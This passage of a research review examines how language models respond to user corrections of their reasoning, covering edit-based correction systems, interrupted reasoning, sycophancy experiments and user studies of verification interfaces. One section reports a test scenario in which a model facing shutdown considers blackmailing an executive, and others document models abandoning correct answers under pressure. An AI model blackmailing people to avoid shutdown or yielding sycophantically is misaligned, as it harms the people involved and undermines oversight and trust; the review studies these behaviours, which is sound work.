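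A person working alone could solve a problem for \$0.125 and was right 93.2% of the time on SingleEq, almost as often as the system with voting. The system took 16.8 seconds per question compared with the person's 60, but it cost four times as much, nearly all of it for model calls. If those calls were free, the system would cost \$0.025 per question, a fifth as much as a person working alone.

To choose between such plans, they used a standard utility function from economics, $u = x_1^c x_2^d$, where $x_1$ is the amount of model use and $x_2$ the amount of human labour. Satisfaction ratings from five users gave $c = 2.05$ and $d = 1.94$. Utility is highest when a share $c/(c+d)$ of the budget, here about 51%, is spent on the model. The plan above spent 95% on it. Five users are too few to settle the exponents, but the gap suggests that the system used too many model calls relative to human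 labour.

*Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole cycle. The system also samples several chains, and edits one when fewer than half of them agree on an answer. It turns each sentence of the chain into a question, searches Wikipedia or Google, and replaces the sentence with an answer drawn from the results. Then the model answers the original question again.

If a chain claims that the US president born on 4 August 1961 was John Kennedy, the system should search for which president was born on that date, because a search for Kennedy's birthday would return facts about the wrong man. On 2WikiMultihop, whose questions require several linked facts, the method's accuracy was 33.6%, compared with 27.7% for majority voting. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a chain's logic was generally intact even when its facts were wrong, so replacing the facts could be enough. The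 method helps less when the logic is faulty.

### How Deep Interaction processes an edit

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, developed a system that sends an edited chain back as a new prompt. The user changes the displayed chain as she would a document, and software prepares the result for the model:

1. It compares the old and new versions, much as a word processor tracks changes, and splits the chain into the text before the edit, the edit itself, and the text after it.
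2. In the text before the edit, it deletes stock phrases such as "to solve this" and masks the numbers.
3. It puts the edit between double asterisks to highlight it.
4. It removes the text after the edit, except for any section headings.
5. A second language model, the "reprompter", rewrites what remains more concisely.
6. The software joins this text to the original question and sends both to the model without the earlier conversation.

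In the Hubble example, step 3 of the chain, including the 33, would disappear. The model might receive the question followed by "Find the launch year and subtract. \*\*Hubble launched in 1990.\*\*" The model could still take 2025 from the question.

Removing the later steps matters because they often inherit the error, and users don't always delete or repair them all. The reasons for masking numbers and rewording are more speculative. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model that reads its old text again tends to continue it in the old way. Their proof starts from the fact that each new word depends only on the text before it. For a question $x$ and the first $k$ words of a reply, $y_{\le k}$,

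$$p(y_{k+1:T} \mid x,\, y_{\le k}) = p(y_{k+1:T} \mid x \circ y_{\le k}),$$

where $\circ$ joins two texts and $T$ is the length of the reply. This is true by definition if the text really is identical. But an edited chain is different text, and a chat system also marks whether the user or the model wrote each part. The formula therefore doesn't show that a model will repeat its mistake after an edit. The experiments are better evidence.

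### What editing added

The largest experiment used STEM20K, a set of 20,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, from college-entrance to university level. The table shows the share of these questions that Qwen-VL-Max had solved after each round of correction. In the expert mode, corrections could include part of the calculation.

| Rounds of correction | Dialogue | Editing | Editing, expert mode |
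|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.15% | 54.15% | 54.15% |
| One | 65.18% | 74.89% | 82.36% |
| Two | 72.93% | 79.27% | 86.45% |
| Three | 78.72% | 81.52% | 89.55% |
| Four | 80.35% | 86.69% | 92.41% |

The model started with 45.85% of the questions wrong. One round of dialogue fixed about 24% of those, and one round of editing about 45%. After four rounds the figures were 57% and 71%. (The test ran twice, and a question counted as solved if either run succeeded, which flatters both methods.)

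The abstract claims an improvement of "over 25%" in correction success, which is a relative gain in the share of corrections that fixed the targeted step. In mathematics, for example, that share rose from 55.18% to 72.20%, a relative gain of 31%, or 17 percentage points. The relative gains with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 were smaller, between 14% and 18%. The introduction claims "over 25% higher accuracy", but accuracy on STEM20K after one round rose by about 15% in relative terms, or 9.7 points.

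Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested it on Gaokao-MM, a set of Chinese college-entrance questions with images. Replacing the edit with three rounds of relevant dialogue lowered the correction rate by 10.89%. Leaving out the reprompter lowered it by 17.57%, and leaving out the pruning, highlighting, masking and removal of later steps lowered it by 23.31%. Preparing the text seems to matter more than the edit that gives the method its name. They removed those four operations together, so the test doesn't show whether any one of them, such as masking numbers, helps.

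Small models gained little more from editing than from dialogue. After one round on Gaokao-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 41.8% of the questions with editing and 40.6% with dialogue, up from 19.8%. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 69.7% with editing and 65.5% with dialogue.

Deep Interaction's lead over Interactive Reasoning, which has its own editing interface called Hippo, was also slim. Deep Interaction reached 96.8% after five rounds and Interactive Reasoning reached 96.1%, but Interactive Reasoning was ahead by 0.1 points after four rounds. Two methods that rely on the model to correct itself did much worse, at 87.3% and 90.6%. These results are better evidence for outside corrections than for any particular way of delivering them.

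Editing also used about 40% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) than dialogue. But the model reread the whole conversation in every round of dialogue, so a dialogue system that shortened its history would narrow the gap.

### Did the edits carry the answer?

Most of these corrections came from QAgent, a simulated user. In QAgent, one language model compares another's answer with the reference solution and writes feedback, which may therefore reveal the right answer.

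This happens in published examples. In one, the model had to find the coordinates of a point, and the feedback gave the x-coordinate as 3/2. In another, about two batteries, the feedback spelled out every comparison that made option D the listed answer. It also included the false claim that a steeper line on the graph of voltage against current means a smaller internal resistance. A steeper line means a larger one, as an earlier message from the same simulated user had said. The model adopted the false rule and chose D.

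Both examples come from the dialogue runs, so leaked answers alone don't explain why editing did better. But the two methods may have received unequal help. In a question about the length of a truck's push rod, the dialogue feedback gave the correct angle. The editing guidance also gave the formula, both known lengths and the cosine, leaving only arithmetic. Both runs reached the right length.

The expert mode gives a rough idea of how much such differences can affect results. Fuller corrections raised the first-round result from 74.89% to 82.36% with the same method of delivery. That gain of 7.5 points is not much smaller than the 9.7-point difference between editing and dialogue.

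Other edits left substantial reasoning to the model. In one physics problem, a string joins weights of 10 and 6 newtons, and the model had wrongly assumed that they don't accelerate. A person wrote that the heavier weight pulls the lighter one along and that a net force of 4 newtons is divided between them by mass. The reprompter dropped the figure of 4 but kept the idea that the net force is the difference between the weights. The model then solved the problem, even though its earlier phrase about constant velocity was still in the prompt.

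When training the reprompter, the researchers kept a shortened hint only if a model that read it answered correctly. This favors hints that lead to correct answers, whether or not they preserve what the user meant. GPT-4o judged that the reprompter preserved the user's correction in 87.2% of 617 cases. In the other 79, the correction still succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 89.0% when the rewrite was accurate. The rest of the prompt, or simply another attempt, presumably explains many of the successes in those 79 cases. Tyen and colleagues likewise found that restarting at a random step fixed some wrong answers.

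Zhou and colleagues compared QAgent with university students on 200 of the hardest questions the model had first got wrong. The students' corrections led to the right answer on 10 questions after one round and 172 after four. QAgent's corrections led to 0 and 150, so people can correct the model at least as well as QAgent does. QAgent's running totals were exactly 0, 50, 100 and 150, which suggests the team chose the questions by how many rounds QAgent had needed. The comparison doesn't show how often either side's corrections contained the answer.

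A fairer test would give the model the same correction both as a comment and as an edit to its reasoning, and would use only corrections that don't state the answer. The Hubble correction doesn't state it, because the model still has to subtract after being given 1990. Zhou and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Does inserted text steer a model like its own?

A user who rewrites a step assumes that the model will treat her sentence as it would one of its own. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using fictional scenarios about decisions. In one, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as "But is that ethical?", and let the model continue.

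Some of the inserted sentences were written by hand, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. On average, sentences from all three sources barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. The researchers also had the model generate many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some types stopped the blackmail altogether.

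Part of the difference may come from how well the sentences fit their context. For example, the model wrote "However, that's speculative" directly after a far-fetched plan. A stock expression of doubt is vaguer and easier to ignore. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote a sentence.

In mathematics, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for sentences that the model generated. The blackmail scenario showed the reverse, with 24.5% for handwritten sentences and 11.4% for generated ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. A corrected launch year is closer to a mathematical correction than to an appeal to ethics, so a user's own wording may work well enough. When she wants the model to reconsider a judgement, she may do better to have it generate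 several versions of the step and keep the one she agrees with. Generating more versions won't help if the model lacks the right fact, so if it writes 1992 every time, she has to type in 1990 herself.

These findings also matter for experiments, such as Jia and Mu's, that test a step's influence by altering it. A model may ignore or correct a sentence it didn't write, so the test can understate how much the original step mattered.

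If a user deletes a step, the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues measured how persistently this happens. They regenerated the chain from the point where the sentence stood and looked for the closest match in the new text. If the match was similar enough, they regenerated from there, and they counted the rounds until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds. Planning statements were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more. A user who deletes "Hubble launched in 1992" should therefore check whether the year reappears later, or replace it with the right year instead.

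### Correcting a model while it reasons

A long trace can take minutes, and a user who notices a mistake early may not want to wait for it to finish. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model receives new information partway through its reasoning. They took mathematics and programming problems, changed a condition in each, let a model begin on the changed version, then inserted an update that restored the original condition. The model kept its existing trace and continued from there.

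Performance fell by up to 60% when the update came late. A model that is nearly finished has already written a lot based on the old condition, and an interruption leaves all of that text in place. Deep Interaction avoids this by deleting the text that follows an edit.

The model often rejected the update, even though the instructions had warned it to expect updates. Wu and colleagues call this behaviour "self-doubt". In a problem about judges' scores, the update changed the lowest possible score from 0 to 1. The model noted that the lowest score was originally 0 and went back and forth without settling on the new range. For interruptions 30% of the way through, self-doubt accounted for about 80% of the errors that updates caused. GPT-OSS-20B showed very little self-doubt, while Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small-1.2 showed more.

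After the update, the researchers inserted a few sentences in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user and would now revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. A paraphrase of these sentences worked about as well. The same sentences might also make the model more likely to accept a false update, but the experiment included only correct ones.

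Putting the update in a new user message worked slightly worse than putting it in the trace with this reassurance, but better than putting it in the trace without the reassurance. Some models, such as Qwen3, also had trouble with the format when a user message interrupted their reasoning.

Interrupting the model with an update usually took less text than starting again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B never wrote more than 110% of the text it would have written without an update. Stopping it at 90% and restarting would bring the total to about 190%. Using less text helps only if the answer is right, so restarting may still be better when the correction comes late in a hard problem, especially with a model that does not readily incorporate updates.

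The updates in this experiment corrected the question, whereas a user who corrects Hubble's launch year contradicts something the model said. Wu and colleagues also used mostly open models.

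## Do models accept right corrections and reject wrong ones?

The Hubble telescope launched in 1990. If a model writes 1992 and a user corrects it, the model should accept the correction. If it writes 1990 and a user says the year was 1992, it should keep its answer. But models repeat errors that users have pointed out, and they also give up right answers because users object. The second failure is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong.

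A test of how well a model takes corrections has to measure both how often it rejects right ones and how often it accepts wrong ones. If the test measured only one of these, a model could get a perfect score by always giving in or by never giving in.

### Repeating an error after a correction

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave five models nearly ideal feedback. GPT-4.1 mini compared each wrong answer with the correct one, and on some tasks with a full solution, then wrote feedback on the mistake. A filter masked the correct answer if the feedback contained it. The tested model then tried again, with its earlier attempts and all the feedback in its input, for up to ten rounds.

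The target was the accuracy an ideal model would reach by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that target. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, they ended 3% to 8% below. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

Detailed feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with it, compared with 46.6% when it learned only that its answer was wrong. (AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so this is a difference of eight problems.)

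Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the causes of the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds of feedback, both with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the task, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to use it. Poor feedback accounted for at most 30.8%. The "resistance" category seems to include cases where the model accepted the feedback but couldn't do the mathematics, so the label may not always mean that the model rejected the feedback.

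They also tested several explanations for this resistance to correction. Models that were more confident in their first answers were no more resistant. Neither the popularity of the people and things in a question nor the number of reasoning steps it needed made a consistent difference. Different models kept failing different questions, so the questions alone don't explain the resistance. Making the output more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, though on multiple-choice questions some of that gain may come from simple elimination. The models still stayed below the target.

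More recent results are better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took good answers and planted one fault in each, for example by naming the wrong programming library. With simulated user feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the faults, compared with 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without.

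Jiang and colleagues' models had to solve problems they had just failed, whereas Gemini had to repair one fault in an otherwise sound answer, which it could usually do without help. Feedback seems to work well when the model can handle the rest of the task.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found a similar limit. They gave ten open models problems that each model solved at most once in eight attempts, and began the reasoning with part of a stronger model's correct solution. No model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten. The best result in programming was 47.3%, but most of the guiding text already contained the answer. So even if a model fully accepts a user's correction to one step of a hard problem, it may make a new mistake later.

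### Giving up a right answer

*Certainty robustness* (2026) tested the opposite failure by telling three commercial models "You are wrong!" whether or not they were. The table shows the results.

| Model | Right before | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 11 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 11 | 114 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 11 | 166 |

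Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its right answers, GPT-5.2 23%, and Gemini 3 Pro 8%, but all three fixed the same number of wrong answers.

An objection without reasons can do more good if the model is allowed a longer reply. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A test that cuts replies short may therefore make objections look more harmful than they are.

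*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two even smaller models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, gave up about 42% and 43% of their right answers and fixed only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

Models can also concede politely without changing their answers, so users have to check the answer itself. In Lee's test, another model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", but gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers.

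How a user objects also affects whether a model changes its answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared users who stated the opposite view with users who only questioned the model's answer. Because the questions were moral, the study measured changes of verdict rather than errors, and it subtracted the changes that occurred with no objection. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated an opposing opinion, but by only 4.7 points when the user mildly disputed its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. Claude Opus 5 moved under neither, but Claude Sonnet 5, also a recent model, moved by 25.5 points toward a stated opinion.

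Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic, where answers are right or wrong. One model recalculated and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any new work. Written calculations planted in the conversation could lead a model to keep its answer despite an objection, whether the answer was right or wrong. This supports deleting faulty reasoning, as Deep Interaction does, instead of leaving it in place and arguing against it.

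Wrong objections that come with reasons can be especially damaging. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) presented wrong suggestions in three ways. Including a wrong solution that one of the tested models had written earlier cut average performance by 34%, while the other two ways cut it by 11% and 7%. This test is closer to a user making a plausible but mistaken correction to the reasoning than most sycophancy tests, which dispute only the final answer.

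*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested models with objections to mathematical and medical answers, escalating from a simple rebuttal to one with a citation. Three open models with three to eight billion parameters gave up right answers at rates of 42.6%, 45.7% and 67.9%. The rates were already between 50.9% and 60.5% before the training stage that rewards answers people prefer, which many researchers blame for sycophancy.

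When a model gives in to a wrong suggestion, its reasoning may still look sensible. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined the sentences that most strongly led one reasoning model to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. About 41% of them gave plausible but incorrect arguments, and another 22% treated the suggestion as a requirement the answer had to meet. A user who reads the new reasoning to confirm her suggestion may therefore find a plausible argument for her own mistake.

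Some evidence suggests that models distinguish good objections from bad ones. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models change a challenged answer more often when it was wrong, and writing out their reasoning reduces changes to right answers more than changes to wrong ones. But they still change many right answers.

### Recovering from planted errors

When a user edits a step instead of objecting to it, a mistaken edit puts an error directly into the model's reasoning. Something similar happened in Zhou and colleagues' battery example, where the model adopted a false rule from the feedback. Researchers can plant errors and measure how often models recover.

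In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven open models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, such as changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text itself. All seven models solved at least 87% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems without a planted error. When an error was planted, DeepSeek-R1 still solved 89.3%, but the other six solved between 9.3% and 66.4%.

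Models sometimes corrected their errors explicitly. Llama 3.3, for example, calculated overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate, then noticed that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected itself. QwQ, an early reasoning model, recovered from errors much more often in its own text (66.4%) than when a different model had written the opening (24.0%). A user's edit may disrupt a model's self-checking simply because the edit doesn't sound like the model's own writing.

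These results are much worse than Jia and Mu's. In Jia and Mu's tests, Gemma-2-9B nearly always recovered on school mathematics, whereas here the larger Gemma 2 27B solved just 12.1% of problems after an error at the start of its own reasoning. Silver and colleagues placed every error near the start and changed meanings as well as numbers, which may explain part of the gap. Recovery rates evidently depend on the errors as much as on the model. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) placed a wrong first step inside the reasoning of several models, and only Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected.

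*MAGIC*, by Wu, Seoh and colleagues, tests whether models repair errors taken from actual model reasoning about photographs. Four annotators went through the reasoning and rewrote each wrong step. The researchers then gave five models chains of reasoning that each ended at a wrong step and let them continue. They counted a repair if a later step matched the annotators' correction. The repair rate ranged from 26.0% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, and within the Qwen family it rose with size. The models never saw the corrections, so the test shows how often they notice an error without help, not how they respond to a person's correction.

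Li and Goyal tested a distraction rather than an error by interrupting each model's reasoning with the beginning of its own reasoning about a different question. On problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the 15 models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in programming. General ability did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

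Li and Goyal's results don't show that models that recover well are worse at taking advice, though one might expect this because both involve text from outside. OpenThinker3-7B recovered on 85.6% of the mathematics problems and LIMO-32B on 29.3%, but they solved almost the same share of hard problems with guidance, 9.1% and 8.8%. However, guidance helped every model so little that the comparison could hardly have revealed a trade-off.

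### When corrections help overall

Whether corrections raise accuracy depends on how often each failure occurs and on how accurate the model was at the start. Let $a$ be its initial accuracy. The user wrongly objects to a share $c$ of the right answers, and the model surrenders in a share $g$ of those cases. She detects a share $d$ of the wrong answers, and her correction repairs a share $r$ of those she detects. The final accuracy is

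$$a(1 - cg) + (1 - a)dr.$$

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that become right. The table shows the result for $a = 0.8$, $c = 0.15$, $g = 0.5$, $d = 0.5$ and $r = 0.6$, and how it changes when some of these inputs change. The inputs are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Inputs | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
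|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.740 | 0.060 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Surrender halved ($g = 0.25$) | 0.770 | 0.060 | 0.800 | 0.830 |
| Surrender and repair both halved | 0.770 | 0.030 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| More accurate model ($a = 0.95$) | 0.879 | 0.015 | 0.950 | 0.894 |

In the first row, the user's corrections leave accuracy unchanged because the model loses as many right answers as it gains. Halving the surrender rate raises accuracy by three points, but only if the model still accepts right corrections at the same rate.

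In the last row, the same user lowers the accuracy of a better model, as repair did in Tyen and colleagues' calculation. To break even at an initial accuracy of 0.95, she could wrongly object to only about 3% of the right answers instead of 15%. In general, corrections help if

$$a < \frac{dr}{dr + cg}.$$

Lee derives the same rule for a user who challenges every answer ($c = d = 1$). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the formula gives $0.660 \times 0.864 + 0.340 \times 0.432 = 0.717$, an increase from 0.660 that matches the measured gain of 5.7 points. A user who can tell right answers from wrong ones should do better by objecting selectively than by challenging everything.

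The formula describes one round with fixed rates. In practice, $g$ and $r$ both depend on how the user words the correction and how readily the model changes its answer, so fixing one failure can worsen the other.

### Remedies and their costs

Making models more resistant to pressure can also make them less likely to accept right corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking task, the training lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 gave up right answers by 32.9 points. But when the model was wrong and received good evidence, the rate at which it corrected itself fell by 48.9 to 53.7 points. Training models both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones reduced this trade-off but did not eliminate it. Lee found a similar effect when he altered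 Qwen3-4B's internal activity. The model stopped giving up right answers, but the share of wrong answers it fixed fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

Instructions take less work but are unreliable. In Lee's test, which used short replies, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy did not consistently keep three models from abandoning right answers.

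Checking the user's claim against sources is more promising, because it separates right corrections from wrong ones instead of making the model resist both. Ma and colleagues gave models that had answered wrongly a note with supporting evidence. When the note was presented as a reference, the models corrected 53.7% to 64.1% of their wrong answers on average. When the same text was presented as the user's opinion, they corrected 40.0% to 55.6%. A user who has looked up Hubble's launch date may therefore do better to paste in the source than to write "I think it was 1990". All the notes were accurate, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have rejected false ones. Searching for sources also takes time, can mislead, as ReasonDiag's searches sometimes did, and helps little when the dispute is about a judgement.

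The assistant could also ask the user why she thinks her correction is right. Her reasons give it something to check, and a user who can't give any may reconsider. But this takes extra effort from users who are right, including those who know a fact but have no source to hand. Reasons can also make a false claim more persuasive, as the wrong solutions in the dice study did, so the assistant has to test them.

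The wording of a correction may also matter. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned four of 20 right answers when asked "Are you sure?" It abandoned none when given a critique of its reasoning, as long as the critique did not also say that the model had made a mistake. Twenty cases are too few to establish a rate, but a user loses nothing by giving a specific correction, such as "Hubble launched in April 1990", instead of writing "You're wrong".

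If a dispute remains, the assistant can show the original and revised versions together and mark the step where they differ, so the old answer is still available if the correction was wrong. The user then has more to read and still has to choose. Letting another model choose is risky. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected pairs of answers in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, preferred the repaired version in 80.9% of cases for Qwen3-8B's answers, but in only 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash's.

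A disputed fact does more damage in memory than in a single conversation, because it can affect later answers whose users never see the dispute. The assistant could keep such a fact out of permanent storage until someone has checked it. Mao and colleagues tested an instruction not to save dubious claims on only one model, where it worked. But a user whose correction is right has to repeat it in each new conversation until someone checks it. And if both sides are right, as users with different kinds of penny can be, deciding in favor of one of them isn't enough.

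## Do people catch and fix more errors with interactive reasoning?

Experiments on interactive reasoning measure whether people notice that an answer is wrong. Some also measure whether people find the faulty step, whether they end up with the right answer, and how long they take. A display can help with one of these and not the others. For example, a model may say that Hubble has been in orbit for 33 years, and a user may feel sure that this is wrong but not see where the error is. She may find the wrong launch year but replace it with another wrong one. Or she may fix it but take longer than if she had worked out the answer herself.

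Some interactive displays let people click through the reasoning but not change it, while others let them correct a step and get a new answer. Neither ReasonDiag's interviews nor TeachMe's test with eight users compared the tool with a plainer display.

### Inspecting planted errors

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four displays of the same solutions. (This is a different team from the one behind *Deep Interaction*.) The 125 participants, students from two US universities, each used only one display to check ten solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit or a missing step. Participants said whether a solution was right and, if not, which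 step was wrong. They couldn't correct anything, and the model didn't answer again.

One problem asks for the area of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The room is 5 feet by 10, so the answer is 50 square feet. The plain version gave the reasoning as ordinary text. The interactive text version showed one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. The program version showed the solution as simple code, beside a panel with the current value of each variable. The graph version drew the quantities as boxes and linked them by operations. All three interactive versions also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers in view, with a separate colour for each quantity.

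| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People were significantly better at both judging solutions and finding the faulty step with each interactive version than with plain text. The three interactive versions did not differ significantly in how well people judged solutions, so the graph's lead there may be due to chance.

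The judgement scores are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A participant who marked all ten as wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average for any group. The interactive displays may have made people better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, or only more willing to object. Each person saw only one correct solution, so it is hard to tell which from the results. People who object more readily will also dispute more correct answers, and models often change a correct answer when a user disputes it.

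Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because people can't do it through suspicion alone. A random guess among four to seven steps would be right 14% to 25% of the time. The rise from 66.1% with plain text to 85.2% with the graph therefore suggests that the graph helped people see where a solution went wrong. Even with plain text, they did far better than Levy and colleagues' participants, who had to pick the step that steered a model's next sentence. Those participants had no way to check their guesses, whereas a reader looking for a false step can check each one against the problem.

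Zhou and colleagues also say that the interactive displays made people faster. The averages differ by five to seven seconds, but times within each group had a standard deviation of about 40 seconds, and no two displays differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for judgement, location and time. Three different measures would almost never give identical results, so this is probably a misprint. The separate figures for the pairwise comparisons of judgement and location don't have this problem.

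The interactive displays changed several things at once. For example, the graph came with the problem's numbers beside it in matching colours, which may have helped as much as the graph itself. The participants could also solve school problems themselves, so they could catch an error by doing the sum and comparing answers. Users can't do this when they don't know how to solve the problem they're asking about.

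### Correcting the model's own errors

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, let people correct the reasoning and used mistakes the model had made itself. Llama 3.3 wrote its solutions either as an ordinary chain of thought or as steps that each stated their goal, premises and result, so that a reader could check a step without rereading the rest. Clicking on part of a step highlighted the earlier parts it relied on.

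Of the 80 online participants, 37 saw the structured form and 43 the ordinary one. Each reviewed the model's answers to four GSM8K problems, two correct and two incorrect. Participants who thought an answer was wrong commented on the step where they saw the mistake. The model then regenerated the steps that followed, and the participant judged the new answer. Both groups could send corrections, so the experiment compares two ways of laying out the reasoning and doesn't test whether being able to correct it helps.

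| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Share of answers judged correctly | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Share of wrong answers fixed, among people who caught at least one | 0.36 (13 people) | 0.60 (24 people) |

People found the structured form significantly easier to use and more useful, in one-sided tests for improvement. They performed worse with it, but neither difference in performance was significant.

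In a study this small, a true difference would have needed to be about 16 points to have a good chance of reaching significance. The standard errors are consistent with the structured form making judgements anywhere from 17 points worse to 5 points better. That range makes a large benefit unlikely and excludes the gains of 7 to 12 points that Zhou and colleagues found.

The repair figures are weaker evidence because they leave out everyone who never caught a wrong answer, which was 24 of the 37 people with structured steps and 19 of the 43 with the ordinary chain. Random assignment made the full groups comparable at the start, but the remaining 13 people with structured steps and 24 with the ordinary chain may not be. For instance, if only the most careful readers caught an error in the structured form, they might also have been better at explaining it.

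One way around this is to count people who caught nothing as having fixed nothing. On that basis, at most 13% of the wrong answers in the structured group ended up right, compared with at most about a third in the ordinary group. (The true shares could be lower, depending on whether the published averages cover both of a person's wrong answers or only the ones she caught.)

The published numbers also limit how many wrong answers people could have caught. The 37 people with structured steps gave 148 verdicts, and 62% of them, or 92, were correct. Only 74 of the answers were right, so at least 18 of the correct verdicts were about wrong answers. Only 13 people caught any wrong answers, and each saw two, so they caught at most 26. The structured group therefore caught between 24% and 35% of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives between 36% and 56% for the group with the ordinary chain.

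This gap could be due to chance. If both forms worked equally well, a difference at least as large as the one between 13 of 37 people and 24 of 43 would occur about 6% of the time. But even readers of the ordinary chain missed at least 44% of the wrong answers, although the problems were school mathematics and the best performers could earn a bonus.

The structured answers were about three times as long, averaging 1,089 tokens compared with 345. Some of the extra length is markup that readers don't see, but the reasoning was also wordier, because a step that stands on its own has to repeat its context. Schröppel suggests the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of structure, and no reading times were reported.

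Errors were also much more common in the experiment than in normal use, where Llama 3.3 solved about 96% of GSM8K problems with the structured prompt. If people fixed 13% of the remaining 4%, accuracy would rise by about half a percentage point. If they disputed 1% of the right answers and changed half of those to wrong ones, they would roughly cancel the gain. People may look for errors less carefully when most answers are right.

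### Editing the steps of a data analysis

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) tested longer tasks with more skilled users. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data each used three tools built on GPT-4 Turbo. One was an ordinary chat, in which users could only send follow-up messages. Stepwise worked through a task one step at a time and showed editable assumptions and code for each step. Phasewise set out the assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then the code, and users could edit all three.

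One task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products in a shop's data. Without help, the model overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and failed to extract proper numbers from the ratings column. With the editable tools, a user could edit the assumptions to say that sub-brands count. Every task had two such faults. The researchers had chosen the tasks and altered the data so that the model failed every task in all ten trial runs with each tool.

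When a participant said a task was finished, the experimenter checked the result and gave a hint if a fault remained. Participants made 36 attempts with each tool.

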